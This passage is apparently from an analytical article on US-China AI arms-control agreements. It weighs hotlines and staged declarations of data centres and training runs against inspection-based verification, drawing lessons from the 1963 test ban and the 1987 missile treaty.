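The safest agreements in the table are safe because they restrain countries very little. A hotline would not stop either country from building a model that nobody could control. It might make that more likely, if politicians cited the hotline as proof that they were dealing with the danger. The 1963 test ban is a discouraging example. It ended most radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

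Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that modest steps can lead to larger ones. In the second of their six stages, the two governments would tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of major training runs. In the third, they would test verification equipment while negotiating the limits. Early declarations would give each side figures to compare with later ones, so a government that meant to hide chips would have to start lying sooner. The drawback is that working through the stages would take years, giving a determined cheat much longer to prepare than the one year the AI Futures Project assumed when it estimated how many chips China could hide.

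The objection to strong agreements is that neither military would let foreigners look inside its computers. Armies have accepted a good deal of inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could each be stationed outside one of the other side's missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles that came out, but they could not go in. Similar monitoring of a military data centre could show that no chips had left, and taps on the cables could record outgoing data. Neither would show whether the chips inside were training a new model. China was not a party to the 1987 treaty, and its army has never had foreign inspectors stationed outside its factories.
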